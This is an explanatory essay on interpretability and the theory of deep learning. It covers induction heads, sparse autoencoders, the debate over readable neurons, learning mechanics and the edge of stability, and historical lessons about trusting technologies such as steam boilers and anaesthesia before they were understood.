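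Weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly at each training step, seems to remove the memorised answers. Once the general method works, those answers no longer lower the loss enough to keep the parameters that store them from shrinking. Networks trained without weight decay or another form of regularisation did not grok, meaning that they did not generalise long after memorising the training data. With enough training data, networks generalised without that delay. But the researchers could not predict when the change would come, and their two measures of progress apply only to this task.

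### Learning from the prompt

A language model can pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt while its parameters stay fixed. Researchers call this in-context learning, and the best-known mechanism behind it is the induction head, an attention head that continues repeated patterns. Suppose a text mentions "Dr Okafor" and later reaches "Dr" again. A head in an earlier layer has copied information about the first "Dr" to the position of "Okafor", marking it as the token that came just before. The induction head's query at the second "Dr" matches that information, so the head attends to "Okafor" and makes it more likely to be predicted next. This mechanism needs two layers, and it works for names that never appeared in training.

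Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic studied induction heads in 2022. They measured in-context learning by how much lower the loss was at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th. Early in training, this difference grew quickly to about 0.4, just as induction heads appeared. One-layer models, which normally can't form these heads, made this jump only when the researchers altered attention so that one layer was enough. Disabling the heads in small models removed much of the in-context learning. For large models, the evidence was only correlational.

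Better prediction of later tokens is also only a rough measure of how well a model has learned a task. In 2025, Kayo Yin and Jacob Steinhardt compared attention heads in 12 language models and found that learning from examples depended mainly on heads that carry a compact representation of the task, especially in the larger models. Many of those heads had behaved as induction heads earlier in training. Induction heads therefore explain copying, and perhaps how more general abilities begin, but only a small part of how a large model learns from examples.

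Other researchers have asked which learning algorithm the whole process resembles. Johannes von Oswald and colleagues showed in 2022 that attention can carry out gradient descent. Suppose the prompt contains pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ) and the task is to fit y = wx. Starting from w = 0, one step on half the squared error gives w = ηΣyᵢxᵢ, so the prediction for a new input x is

ηΣyᵢ(xᵢ · x)

This is attention without the softmax, where xᵢ is the key, yᵢ the value and x the query. With the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4) and a step size of 0.1, the prediction for x = 3 is 3. A second layer can take another step and reach 4.5, closer to the correct answer of 6. Small transformers trained only on such problems learn something close to this. But language models use softmax and train on text, and Lingfeng Shen and colleagues found in 2023 that the order of the examples affected LLaMA differently from how it affected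 gradient descent.

Sang Michael Xie and colleagues proposed in 2021 that the model uses Bayesian inference to work out which task produced the prompt. "France: Paris" fits both "name the capital" and "name the largest city", but "Australia: Canberra" fits only the first. Sewon Min and colleagues found in 2022 that giving the examples random labels barely lowered accuracy on many classification tasks. The proposal would explain this result, because the examples may mainly indicate what kind of task it is. A learner that fitted the random labels would have done much worse.

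But Xie and colleagues proved their result for artificial text with a simple statistical structure. If a model's predictions are Bayesian and the order of the data carries no information, the predictions should not drift on average as the model adds its own sampled outputs to the prompt. In 2024 Fabian Falck and colleagues tested this and found that several large models failed. Both theories describe a computation that a transformer could perform, but neither explains how a real language model handles ordinary prompts.

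### More concepts than neurons

To understand more than particular attention heads, researchers need to divide the rest of a model into parts with meanings. Neurons are the obvious candidates, but many seem "polysemantic", meaning they respond to unrelated things. In one small language model, a single neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

The leading explanation was superposition, in which a network stores concepts in overlapping directions. One theory of scaling laws also relies on this idea. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* illustrates it with two neurons that represent five concepts. If the five directions are evenly spaced, neighbours are 72° apart. One active concept then produces a reading of 1 for itself and 0.31 for each neighbour, and a threshold can remove the smaller readings. But if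 two concepts 144° apart are active, their sum points exactly at the inactive concept between them, which has a reading of 0.62, while the two active concepts have readings of only 0.19. Superposition therefore works best when few concepts are active at once.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to undo the overlap. Given a vector x of the model's internal activity, it computes a long list of features f, most of them zero, and rebuilds x from them:

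f = max(0, Wx + b)

x̂ = Σfᵢdᵢ

Training adjusts each direction dᵢ, along with W and b, to reduce ‖x − x̂‖² + λΣfᵢ, where the second term penalises using many features at once. Researchers then label each feature by looking at the texts that activate it. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) reports that this method split some mixed neurons in InceptionV1, an early image network, into cleaner features.

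In 2024 OpenAI researchers replaced some of GPT-4's internal activity with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, built from 16 million features, and the loss rose to that of a model trained with about a tenth of the computation. Shafran, Geiger and Geva, in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, write that sparse autoencoders also often do poorly in causal tests, in which an experimenter changes a feature and checks the effect.

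Plausible labels are also weak evidence of what a network has learned. In 2009 neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner, and a standard analysis reported brain activity that predicted the emotions in the pictures. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that methods including sparse autoencoders can produce convincing explanations of untrained networks with random parameters. They want researchers to test each finding against explicit alternatives, as statisticians do.

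### Tracing one answer

In 2025 Anthropic researchers led by Emmanuel Ameisen and Jack Lindsey replaced a model's feed-forward layers with a substitute built from sparse features, then graphed how those features activated one another on the way to an answer for a given prompt. For a prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for Texas became active and helped produce "Austin". Swapping in the features for California changed the answer to "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model identified the state as an intermediate step.

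The limits of this method are easier to state than those of most interpretability work. In one of the smaller models, the substitute picked the same next token as the original about half the time. With a larger model, the researchers reported satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The graphs also take each head's attention weights as given, so they don't explain why a head draws on one position rather than another.

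Circuit tracing may not need a substitute for the model's own neurons. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) traced circuits directly through the neurons and found that neurons gave as sparse a description as sparse autoencoders did. About 100 neurons were enough to control whether a verb agreed with its subject, and small groups of neurons mapped a city to its state.

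### A space of words

Gurnee, Sofroniew, Lindsey and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked beyond how a model reaches a single answer. They borrowed the idea of a global workspace from neuroscience, in which a small part of the brain's activity is available for speech and deliberate reasoning while the rest runs automatically.

Their tool, the Jacobian lens, is named after the matrix that records how fast each output of a calculation changes with each input. The lens measures how an internal activation affects the model's later words, averaged over many contexts. If a pattern of activity generally makes "Texas" more likely later, the lens labels it "Texas", even when the model never produces that word. According to MindBlog's *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026), the representations that the lens picks out had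 all five workspace properties that the team tested for. Dehaene and Naccache note in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026) that these representations occupy a band of middle layers.

This lets researchers read some intermediate steps in ordinary words. It covers only a selected part of the computation, since on the workspace analogy most processing happens elsewhere. The averaging can also hide a pattern's effects. If a pattern makes a word more likely in half of all contexts and less likely by the same amount in the other half, its average effect is zero.

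### Are neurons readable after all?

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (15 October 2026), Nick Cammarata argued that researchers had been wrong to give up on neurons. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped make the case for superposition. He now thinks the usual examples of it came from poor tools, flawed architectures and a failure to look for what a neuron's triggers have in common.

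His best-known example is a neuron in InceptionV1 that responds to cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that he now interprets it as a detector of V shapes. The neuron also responds to the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, and round shapes inhibit it.

Networks that learn modular multiplication had looked much messier than those that learn modular addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) found that the mess came from analysing them with the wrong kind of frequency. The network turns multiplication into addition by adding exponents. Modulo 7, for instance, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so 2 × 6 is 3⁵, which is 5. The network is about as clean as the one that adds when it is described in terms of exponents.

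In the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately and calls each a "pole". His preliminary estimate is that about 90 per cent of poles have one main function and about 7 per cent have two related functions. He and his colleagues don't yet understand the remaining 2 to 4 per cent. In 2023 his project at OpenAI interpreted only 1.7 per cent of the neurons in GPT-2 XL, but the blogger thezvi notes in *I Can See Everything* that the Qwen3-32B and GPT-2 XL figures aren't directly comparable. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* gives a closer comparison with the 2023 result. It reports that Cammarata now finds one main meaning for about 70 per cent of neurons in a random sample of 500 from GPT-2 XL.

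With 500 neurons, sampling error is only about two percentage points, so the result depends far more on how "one main meaning" is defined. Neel Nanda, who led the study of modular addition and now leads interpretability at Google DeepMind, thinks Cammarata's definition is too loose. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* quotes him calling the work "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". Cammarata concedes that the percentage depends on the threshold. For example, one neuron responds strongly to the Titanic and weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, which a strict judge could count as three meanings.

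A flexible enough description can fit almost any list, so a better test is whether it predicts what the neuron will do next. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the promised technical paper, was published on 10 November and tries this on a different model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. AI agents wrote descriptions of neurons, and another model used each description to tell text that activates the neuron from random text, with 95 per cent accuracy. This comparison is fairly easy, because most random text has nothing to do with any given neuron. In a harder test, the researchers disabled a neuron and replaced its strong activations with ones predicted from the description. This repaired 73 per cent of the damage that such a replacement could have repaired.

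They also switched off the weakest 92.2 per cent of activations in the model's expert layers (alternative feed-forward layers, of which it uses only a few for each token), and the loss rose by just 2.9 per cent. They are more cautious than the essay, claiming that a majority of neurons have one role or one dominant role and accepting that some are genuinely polysemantic.

Later that month, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same limit on the loss to 23 open models. Larger models needed more neurons for each token, but a smaller share of their total. In the Gemma 3 family, the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000 while the share fell from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent. If 2 to 4 per cent of the 286,000 were as obscure as the poles that Cammarata can't explain, roughly 6,000 to 11,000 obscure neurons would contribute to every token. The post is informal and doesn't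 test the 90 per cent figure, but it shows why a high percentage can still leave a lot unexplained.

Part of the disagreement may arise because some studies examine what a neuron responds to, while others examine what it adds to the model's output. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* found that even the neurons most strongly associated with one concept respond to others too, though usually at different strengths. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, studied outputs. One neuron in a Llama model responds to two unrelated subjects, the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, but adds "John" in both cases. In their samples, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent of cases or fewer.

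The evidence since October therefore supports Cammarata's view that neurons are worth studying directly more than it supports the number 90. It doesn't resolve Nanda's other objection, about completeness. As Hindustan Times reports it, a neuron for pointed objects might do something quite different when it fires together with a neuron for socks. *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* had similarly questioned whether a large enough catalogue of sparse autoencoder features would fully describe a model. In modular addition, the researchers had both the parts and the formula that combines them, but nobody has that formula for a language model.

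### Why training produces these mechanisms

Even the full formula would not explain why training arrived at it. There are partial answers for modular addition. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) argues that training settles on the general method because it is more efficient, meaning that it gives equally confident answers with smaller parameters. A memorising network has to store every training pair, so it needs larger parameters as the data grows, while the trigonometric method does not. This also fits Nanda's observation that the delay before generalisation disappears with enough data.

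Theorists later proved that the trigonometric solution maximises the margin, the gap between the score of the correct answer and that of the highest-scoring wrong answer. Weight decay favours such solutions because a larger margin gives a lower loss for weights of the same overall size. But *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) recounts earlier findings that different training settings can produce different mechanisms for the same task. One-layer networks without attention used all 56 available frequencies, while one-layer transformers used far fewer.

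The argument about neurons is partly about how they form during training. Superposition implies that a network with too few neurons will put unrelated concepts in the same neuron because they rarely occur together. Cammarata proposes that neurons instead grow by branching into related concepts. He describes a neuron that first detected "iy", then "diy", then "do it yourself". He also trained improved versions of InceptionV1 across a 300-fold range of sizes. The smaller networks had coarser neurons, such as one for all cars where a larger network had several for particular kinds, but he found no arbitrary mixtures of concepts.

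That is evidence against superposition in those image networks. For language models, he has examples of how neurons form, but no theory yet predicts from a model's training text which neurons will form.

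## Will there be a scientific theory of deep learning?

In April 2026, Simon and thirteen colleagues argued that a theory of how training shapes a network is beginning to emerge, though they don't claim to have it yet. They call it "learning mechanics" because gradients move a network through the space of possible parameters much as forces move an object through physical space. They give five lines of evidence and compare each to something in physics.

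| Evidence | Example in deep learning | Comparison in physics |
|---|---|---|
| Simplified networks with exact solutions | Deep linear networks | The hydrogen atom |
| Limits that simplify the mathematics | Infinitely wide networks | The ideal gas law |
| Simple laws found by measurement | Scaling laws, the edge of stability | Kepler's laws |
| Theories of training settings | Choosing step sizes with μP | The Reynolds number, which indicates whether a flow will be turbulent |
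| Behaviour common to many systems | Similar representations in different models | Different materials changing phase in similar ways |

### A network with an exact solution

A deep linear network has several layers but no activation functions. The smallest one multiplies its input x by a parameter a and the result by a parameter b, so its output is abx. Suppose the correct output is sx and the loss is ½(s − ab)². With very small steps, gradient descent changes the parameters at the rates

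da/dt = b(s − ab)

db/dt = a(s − ab)

Each parameter's rate is proportional to the other parameter, so if both start near zero, both barely move at first. The quantities a² and b² always change at the same rate, 2ab(s − ab), so a² − b² stays constant. If a and b start equal, they remain equal, and their product u = ab follows

du/dt = 2u(s − u)

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, solved this equation. The time u takes to get from u₀ to u₁ is

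t = (1/2s) log[u₁(s − u₀)/(u₀(s − u₁))]

The table gives the times for a product that starts at one millionth.

| Target s | Time to reach 10% of s | Time to reach 90% of s |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| 2 | 3.1 | 4.2 |
| 1 | 5.8 | 8.0 |

Learning stalls for a long time and then happens quickly, sooner for larger s. A network with one parameter, w, instead reaches 10 per cent of its target after 0.1 units of time and 90 per cent after 2.3, whatever s is. The second layer therefore changes how the network learns without expanding what it can represent.

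With uncorrelated inputs and suitable starting values, a larger deep linear network splits into independent copies of this problem. Each copy learns one pattern linking inputs to outputs, and s is the pattern's strength. Saxe and colleagues trained networks on 32 items arranged in a family tree, each with 1,000 features. If the items were living things, the difference between plants and animals would be a stronger pattern than the difference between robins and canaries, so the network would learn it first. The formula was a reasonable approximation even for a network with tanh activation functions, though Saxe and colleagues warned that this probably depends on the task. The review *Neural networks* (2023) reports that deep linear networks also broadly reproduce how infants learn to distinguish kinds of things.

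The constant a² − b² has counterparts in ordinary networks. Doubling the weights into a ReLU unit and halving the weights out of it leaves the network's output unchanged, and every such symmetry gives a quantity that stays constant during training if the steps are very small. But a deep linear network can learn only linear functions, which rules out almost everything of interest in language. *Make Haste Slowly* (2025) extends the approach to some ReLU networks by building models of them from linear modules.

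### The edge of stability

These solutions assume tiny steps, but engineers use large ones. On a bowl-shaped loss, gradient descent with step size η diverges if the curvature exceeds 2/η, as in the explanation of batch normalisation. For example, with a curvature of 20 and η = 0.11, each step multiplies the distance from the minimum by −1.2, so the parameter swings from one side of the minimum to the other and is 38 times as far away after 20 steps.

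In *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (2021), Cohen, Kaur and colleagues trained a small network on 5,000 photographs, computing every gradient from all of them, and tracked its sharpness, the curvature in the most sharply curved direction. (Cohen is also one of Simon's co-authors.) The sharpness rose until it reached 2/η, which is 200 for their step size η of 0.01. The parameters then began to swing back and forth, further each time, and about 215 steps later the loss spiked. After that, the loss went on falling, unevenly, while the sharpness stayed at about 200. When the researchers cut the step size so that the limit became 300, the sharpness immediately started rising again and levelled off at the new limit.

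Why doesn't training diverge? A toy loss with two parameters illustrates the answer:

L = ½yx² − cy

Here y is the curvature in the x direction, and the term −cy, with c positive, gives training a constant reason to increase it. One step of gradient descent gives

x ← (1 − ηy)x

y ← y + η(c − ½x²)

While x is small, y rises. Once y passes 2/η, every step flips the sign of x and increases its magnitude. When x² exceeds 2c, y starts to fall, and once it is below 2/η the swings in x shrink again. So y hovers around 2/η. *Self-Stabilization* (2022) derived a feedback loop of this kind for more general losses. *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) proved for one simple function that training ends with sharpness close to 2/η.

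Theorists have since turned this into predictions. *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (2024) replaces the jagged path of the parameters with a smooth average path, the central flow, and accurately predicts where training will go over many steps. Computing the flow is feasible only for small networks on small datasets, and the method may not work well with ReLU. *The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability* (2026) calls the original derivation heuristic and gives a more careful one, assuming that the loss forms a sharp valley. *Edge Flow* (2026) also tracks the size of the swings, which lets it reproduce, imperfectly, how sharpness first overshoots the limit.

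I find this the best of the five lines of evidence, because researchers found an unexpected regularity, explained much of it and then made predictions they could check. The setting they explained is still some way from how language models are trained. Engineers almost never compute gradients from all their data at once, and with mini-batches the sharpness doesn't settle at a fixed value. Simon and colleagues also acknowledge that nobody has a quantitative explanation of why sharpness rises in realistic networks, or knows how the limit on sharpness affects what the networks learn.

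### Similar representations

A network's representation of an input is the internal activity that the input produces. Researchers can compare two networks' representations without matching up their neurons, by checking whether the same inputs have similar representations in both. For example, they can give photographs to a vision model and their captions to a language model, then check whether photographs with similar representations have captions with similar representations. Simon and colleagues cite evidence that representations are often alike across architectures, training objectives and even kinds of data, and that they become more alike as models get larger and better.

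If different models converge on similar representations, a theory could concentrate on what they have in common. But how alike two models are depends on the measure. Suppose both place cats next to dogs, cars next to lorries and oaks next to pines, but one places the animals nearer the trees and the other places them nearer the vehicles. Their nearest neighbours are identical, but their overall arrangements differ. Simon and colleagues note recent work showing that the apparent convergence depends crucially on the choice of measure, and they list finding the right one as an open problem.

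### What the theory would leave out

Proponents of learning mechanics want a theory of averages and other coarse quantities. They say it "will not and should not aim to describe everything", since a map with all the detail of the world would be as big as the world. They expect it to fail for many small or handcrafted networks, and to be too low-level to explain what a model's features mean. They compare learning mechanics to physics, mechanistic interpretability to biology, and the study of a model's abilities, personality and goals to psychology.

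Lawrence Chan, who also wrote the essays on generalisation bounds, objects to this restriction in *Quick Paper Review*. He points out that such a theory offers no hope of understanding the algorithms in any particular network, let alone auditing one. He concludes that it would fall short of a scientific theory of deep learning even if it achieved everything its proponents want.

Simon and colleagues reply that a theory of training could help interpretability as physics helps biology. It could establish when interpretability's assumptions hold, such as that each feature corresponds to a direction in the network's activity. It could also explain why particular mechanisms form, as theorists have begun to do for modular addition. That would be valuable, but it doesn't answer Chan's point about auditing, because two networks can follow the same laws of training and learn different things from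 different data.

### Decades of work, few uses

Researchers have sought a theory of neural networks for decades without finding one, which may suggest that none exists. Simon and colleagues answer that deep learning's practical success is recent, that large models have revealed regularities nobody could have studied before, and that other sciences also took decades to develop. This is a fair reply to the claim that a theory is impossible, but a weaker one to the complaint that existing theory has few uses.

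Chan thinks the field has mostly explained phenomena that people already knew about, and reports that engineers he has talked to don't find academic theory useful for language models. His main exception is μP, though he says one can also derive it from experiments or a simple toy model. Imbue, a company that supports the research and employs Simon, wrote when the paper came out that developers now use μP to train language models at full scale. The paper also lists optimisers inspired by theory and methods for tracing a model's behaviour back to its training data.

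Within days Chan partly retracted his criticism. He had thought μP was the work of one brilliant person, Greg Yang. After more reading, he realised that Yang had built on earlier mean-field work, including studies at Google Brain of how signals pass through a network before training. He now saw a research tradition that had made cumulative progress and whose predictions held up in practice, and said he would recommend it to mathematically minded newcomers. But he still thought researchers were far from establishing the strong claim of a theory that explains why large networks generalise, why particular architectures work and which features they learn.

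Another objection is that the networks theorists can solve are far simpler than language models. Deep linear networks compute only linear functions, and the neural tangent kernel leaves out feature learning. Theorists have solved a few special cases that avoid both limitations, but they haven't found a general method. Simon and colleagues accept that a theory of language models will take considerable time, and argue that "local theories" of single ingredients can be useful before then. The work on step sizes supports this argument, but it doesn't show that the local theories will eventually combine into one theory.

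### A theory of data

Perhaps theorists should be studying data instead of training. All learning methods do equally well when averaged over every possible way of labelling new examples, so a method that succeeds must be exploiting some structure in real data. A commenter on Chan's review argued that theories of training are already sophisticated, and that their poor connection to the best language models suggests the missing complexity is in the data. As an example, the commenter said that writing Ruby code is obviously more like writing Python code than like designing a jet turbine, but no theory shows how to work this out from the loss functions alone.

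Chan replied that the learning method matters too, since a rock doesn't generalise however much data it receives. He also asked why the failure of one kind of theory should make anyone expect another kind to succeed. Simon and colleagues say a theory needs to cover both data and training, and they list the structure of natural data among their open problems. Researchers know some of that structure, such as the power law that word frequencies follow, but they don't know which few statistics of a text determine what a model learns from it.

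### Singular learning theory

The statistician Sumio Watanabe developed another approach, singular learning theory. It starts from the fact that many settings of a network's parameters compute the same function, and that some functions have far more of these settings than others.

The two-parameter network, which multiplies its input by ab, shows this. If a and b are picked at random between −2 and 2, ab has about a 1.7 per cent chance of being within 0.01 of 0 and about a 0.35 per cent chance of being within 0.01 of 1. The function that always outputs zero therefore takes up about five times as much of the parameter space as the function that copies its input. If the tolerance shrinks to 0.0001, the ratio rises to about eight. This happens because ab = 0 whenever either parameter is zero, and the two lines of solutions cross.

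In Bayesian learning, which weights every parameter setting by how well it fits the data, functions that take up more of the parameter space have an advantage. This could explain why large networks prefer simple solutions, and some researchers use the theory to study training as a series of sudden transitions between solutions. However, gradient descent follows a single path instead of weighing every setting, and nobody has fully connected the two. The theory also shows that networks favour some functions, but not that those functions suit real data. Simon and colleagues regard the researchers working on this theory as pursuing the same goal with different tools.

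### AI systems as theorists

Human theorists may be wasting their time if AI systems will soon understand deep learning better than people do. Simon and colleagues reply that theory is already useful, that for a while progress will probably come from people working with AI, and that overseeing AI systems requires a theory people can follow. Chan finds this their weakest answer, largely because he doubts that current theory is useful.

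*Reciprocity can halve what a mechanical network can learn*, a September 2026 paper on learning in physical networks, is an example of such cooperation. The researchers used Anthropic's Claude for editing, programming and numerical checks, but formulated the mathematical claims and verified the proofs themselves. This fits the prediction that people and AI will work together, but one paper is weak evidence of how long people will keep the leading role.

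### What would count as success

Chan also asked why anyone should assume that an adequate explanation exists. The success of large models might depend on countless details of language and the world, with no short account of how they combine. Scaling laws and the edge of stability are evidence that some properties of training have simple explanations, but not that all the important ones do. Physicists can describe a gas without knowing much about its molecules, but whether a metal beam will crack depends on the flaws in that particular beam. What a language model knows, or how it behaves on an unusual prompt, may likewise depend on the details of that particular model.

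Simon and colleagues have set tests that learning mechanics could fail. They expect a theory to solve their ten open problems within the next decade, including predicting the exponents of scaling laws in advance and removing the need to tune training settings. Much of the work also depends on their hypothesis that real networks approximate infinitely large ones, as a weather model's grid approximates continuous air. A general benefit of finite size that nothing else could provide would refute it. Chan would want new insights of clear practical use, and an account of generalisation, architecture and features, so learning mechanics could pass Simon and colleagues' tests without satisfying him.

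Publications since April look more like a collection of theories than a single one. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length treatment, sets out what each theory controls, assumes and leaves out. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026), a review from November, still describes its results as targets for a future mechanistic theory. Work on the edge of stability is more unified, and *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling* (2026) brings together several competing models.

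## Can a technology be trusted before it is understood?

People already rely on language models without a theory of why they work. Many older technologies also worked before anyone could explain them. LeCun listed some in 2017 when he answered the charge that machine learning was alchemy. The telescope came before optics, the steam engine before thermodynamics, the aeroplane before aerodynamics, radio before information theory, and the computer before computer science.

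The last two examples on LeCun's list, radio and the computer, are doubtful. James Clerk Maxwell predicted radio waves in the 1860s, decades before anyone sent a message with them, and Alan Turing worked out in 1936 what a general-purpose computer could and couldn't do, before engineers had built one. The rest of the list is roughly right, but LeCun was defending invention without theory, which is a separate question from trust. Someone boarding a steamboat needs a reason to think the boiler will hold, whether it comes from theory or from something else.

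### What people had instead of theory

| Technology | First use | Theory |
|---|---|---|
| Steam engine | Newcomen's pump, 1712; Watt's condenser, about 1765 | Carnot, 1824; Clausius and Kelvin, about 1850 |
| Ether as an anaesthetic | Public demonstration, 1846 | Still incomplete |
| Aspirin | On sale from 1899 | Vane, 1971 |
| Powered aeroplane | The Wright brothers, 1903 | Kutta and Joukowski on lift, 1902 to 1906; Prandtl on whole wings, 1918 |

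Thermodynamics explains how much work an engine can get out of heat, but it can't predict when a boiler will burst, which was the main danger to passengers. That danger grew when Richard Trevithick began building engines that ran at much higher pressure than Watt's, in about 1801 according to History Skills' *The dangers and disasters of early steam technology*. In September 1803 a boiler exploded at Greenwich. The blog post *Why programs fail and get hacked* (2005) quotes the historian Richard Hills, who says the boy who knew how to work the engine had gone to catch eels, and a labourer stopped it without releasing the safety valve. Trevithick then added a second valve that the operator couldn't adjust, and a lead plug that melted if the water ran low.

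The theory that mattered for safety was much simpler than thermodynamics. In a cylinder of radius r, with walls of thickness t and steam at pressure p, the stress in the walls is

stress = pr/t

A boiler with a radius of 0.75 metres and plates 10 millimetres thick, working at a pressure of 0.7 megapascals (about 100 pounds per square inch), has a stress of 52.5 megapascals in its plates. Wrought iron breaks at around 300 megapascals, so the boiler seems nearly six times as strong as it needs to be. But if the riveted joints have only 60 per cent of the plate's strength, and rust has thinned the plates to 7 millimetres, that margin shrinks to 2.4. Engineers built in a large margin because they couldn't know the state of every joint. Inspectors also tested boilers by filling them with cold water and pumping it above the working pressure. Water barely compresses, so a weak boiler would leak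 or split instead of exploding.

Learning from accidents took much longer. Marten's *Records of Steam Boiler Explosions* (1872) gave brief accounts of explosions from the files of an English company that inspected and insured boilers. After an accident in 1906, a five-person board drafted rules that the Massachusetts legislature endorsed, according to *The True Harnessing of Steam*, published by the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME). ASME published its first full boiler code in 1914, 111 years after the Greenwich explosion, over the objections of some manufacturers and railway managers. Such rules and better steel helped make boiler explosions rare during the twentieth century. By then explosions had killed thousands of people, including more than 1,100 on the steamboat *Sultana* in 1865.

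The Wright brothers had little usable theory of flight but a lot of measurements. The mathematics of fluids without friction implied that a body moving steadily through air meets no resistance at all. Designers instead used an empirical formula for lift:

L = kSV²C

Here S is the wing's area, V is its speed, and C depends on its shape and angle. The accepted value of the constant k was 0.005, with units in pounds, square feet and miles per hour. When their 1901 glider lifted far less than the formula predicted, the Wrights built a small wind tunnel and compared as many as 200 wing shapes. They also found that k was nearer 0.0033, so a designer using the old value would expect 50 per cent more lift than he got. They flew their next glider hundreds of times over soft sand before adding an engine.

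Walter Vincenti, an aeronautical engineer who became a historian, used propellers to show how engineers design without an adequate theory. Between 1916 and 1926, William Durand and Everett Lesley tested model propellers in a wind tunnel at Stanford. They systematically varied the pitch, width and shape of the blades, and published the results for designers to use. Vincenti calls this method parameter variation. Shazeer's trials of gated layers and the training runs behind scaling laws are also examples of it.

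A little theory made the propeller results much more useful. Two propellers of the same shape work alike, to a good approximation, if V/(nD) is the same for both, where V is the airspeed, n the number of turns per second and D the diameter. For a 3-metre propeller turning 20 times a second at 40 metres a second, the ratio is 0.67. To match it, a 0.9-metre model in a wind of 20 metres a second must turn 33 times a second. The rule stops working when the blade tips approach the speed of sound. Engineers have a comparable rule, μP, for the step size used in training a language model, but they have none that predicts whether a small model's behaviour will carry over to a large one.

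Doctors adopted ether quickly because anyone could see that the patient lay still during surgery. Some failures were also visible. In January 1848, 15-year-old Hannah Greener died within minutes of inhaling chloroform before an operation on her toe. But no single doctor could measure how often such deaths happened. Henry Beecher and Donald Todd reviewed about 600,000 anaesthetics given in American hospitals from 1948 to 1952 and found that anaesthesia contributed to roughly one death per 1,560 cases. At that rate, more than half of doctors who had each given 1,000 anaesthetics would never have seen such a death. Better monitoring has since made these deaths far rarer, although scientists still can't fully explain how anaesthetics remove consciousness.

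Aspirin's long record was good evidence that it relieved pain, but rare harm took much longer to discover. Around 1980, some 80 years after aspirin went on sale, researchers linked it to Reye's syndrome, a rare and often fatal illness in children recovering from infections such as flu. They found the link by comparing children who had the syndrome with children who didn't, without knowing the mechanism. After public warnings, reported American cases dropped from a peak of 555 in a year to no more than 36 a year from 1987.

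People also tend to pick their precedents from technologies that turned out well, so those precedents can't show how often it is a mistake to trust a technology before understanding it. A counterexample is thalidomide, a sedative that went on sale in 1957 with a reputation for being unusually safe and caused severe birth defects in about 10,000 babies before it was withdrawn.

### Trusting a process nobody can check

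Philosophers have asked whether good results are enough to justify trust in computers. Paul Humphreys calls a process epistemically opaque to a person if that person doesn't know all the steps that matter for justifying its result. It is *essentially* opaque if no human could know them all.

*Grounds for Trust* (Durán and Formanek, 2018) distinguishes having access to a computation's steps from being able to check them. A programmer who knows her hardware can account for every step of a program that prints "hello world". A large simulation has too many steps for anyone to check in a lifetime, even with a complete record, and the same is true of a language model whose weights are public. Checking every step could also establish that the chip had multiplied correctly, but not that the model's answer was true.

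Durán and Formanek's solution comes from Alvin Goldman's reliabilism, which holds that a belief is justified if it results from a process that mostly produces true beliefs. In Goldman's example, a good cup from an espresso machine today gives you reason to expect another tomorrow only if the machine is reliable. For simulations, Durán and Formanek name four sources of evidence for reliability: checks of the program against its mathematics and against observations, agreement between different models, a record of earlier successes and failures, and the judgement of experts.

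Durán and Formanek illustrate agreement between models with two simulations of an epidemic in Italy. One represented individuals and their contacts, while the other represented whole populations linked by travel. Both predicted nearly the same timing, but the second predicted that 5 to 10 per cent more of the population would fall ill, because it left out the detailed structure of contacts. Their agreement is good evidence about the timing, unless both models share a mistake. Durán and Formanek also require evidence that each source is itself reliable, and admit they can't say where this chain of justification ends.

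Humphreys later objected that a process can be right nearly always and still make an error so bad that nobody should trust it. *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (Durán, 2025) takes up the objection and uses the Ariane 5 rocket as one example. The rocket's guidance software included a module that had worked well on Ariane 4. Ariane 5 followed a different path, and a number representing its horizontal speed exceeded 32,767, the largest value the program could store for it. The rocket destroyed itself about 37 seconds after launch.

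Durán's reply depends on whether an error is random or systematic. If the error doesn't recur when the program runs again under similar conditions, he would treat it as bad luck and go on trusting the program. That makes sense for a temporary hardware fault, but less so for a language model that picks its tokens at random, since a flaw that appears in one run in 1,000 will almost certainly not recur on the next.

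Durán thinks that when errors are systematic, trust should depend on the conditions of use. A face-recognition program that is reliable for uncovered faces may not be reliable for people in masks. But a user has to know which conditions matter, and the Ariane engineers found out too late. Durán points out that formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification, would have caught their error. Engineers could have written that specification because they knew what the module was supposed to do, but nobody knows how to write one for everything a general-purpose language model should do.

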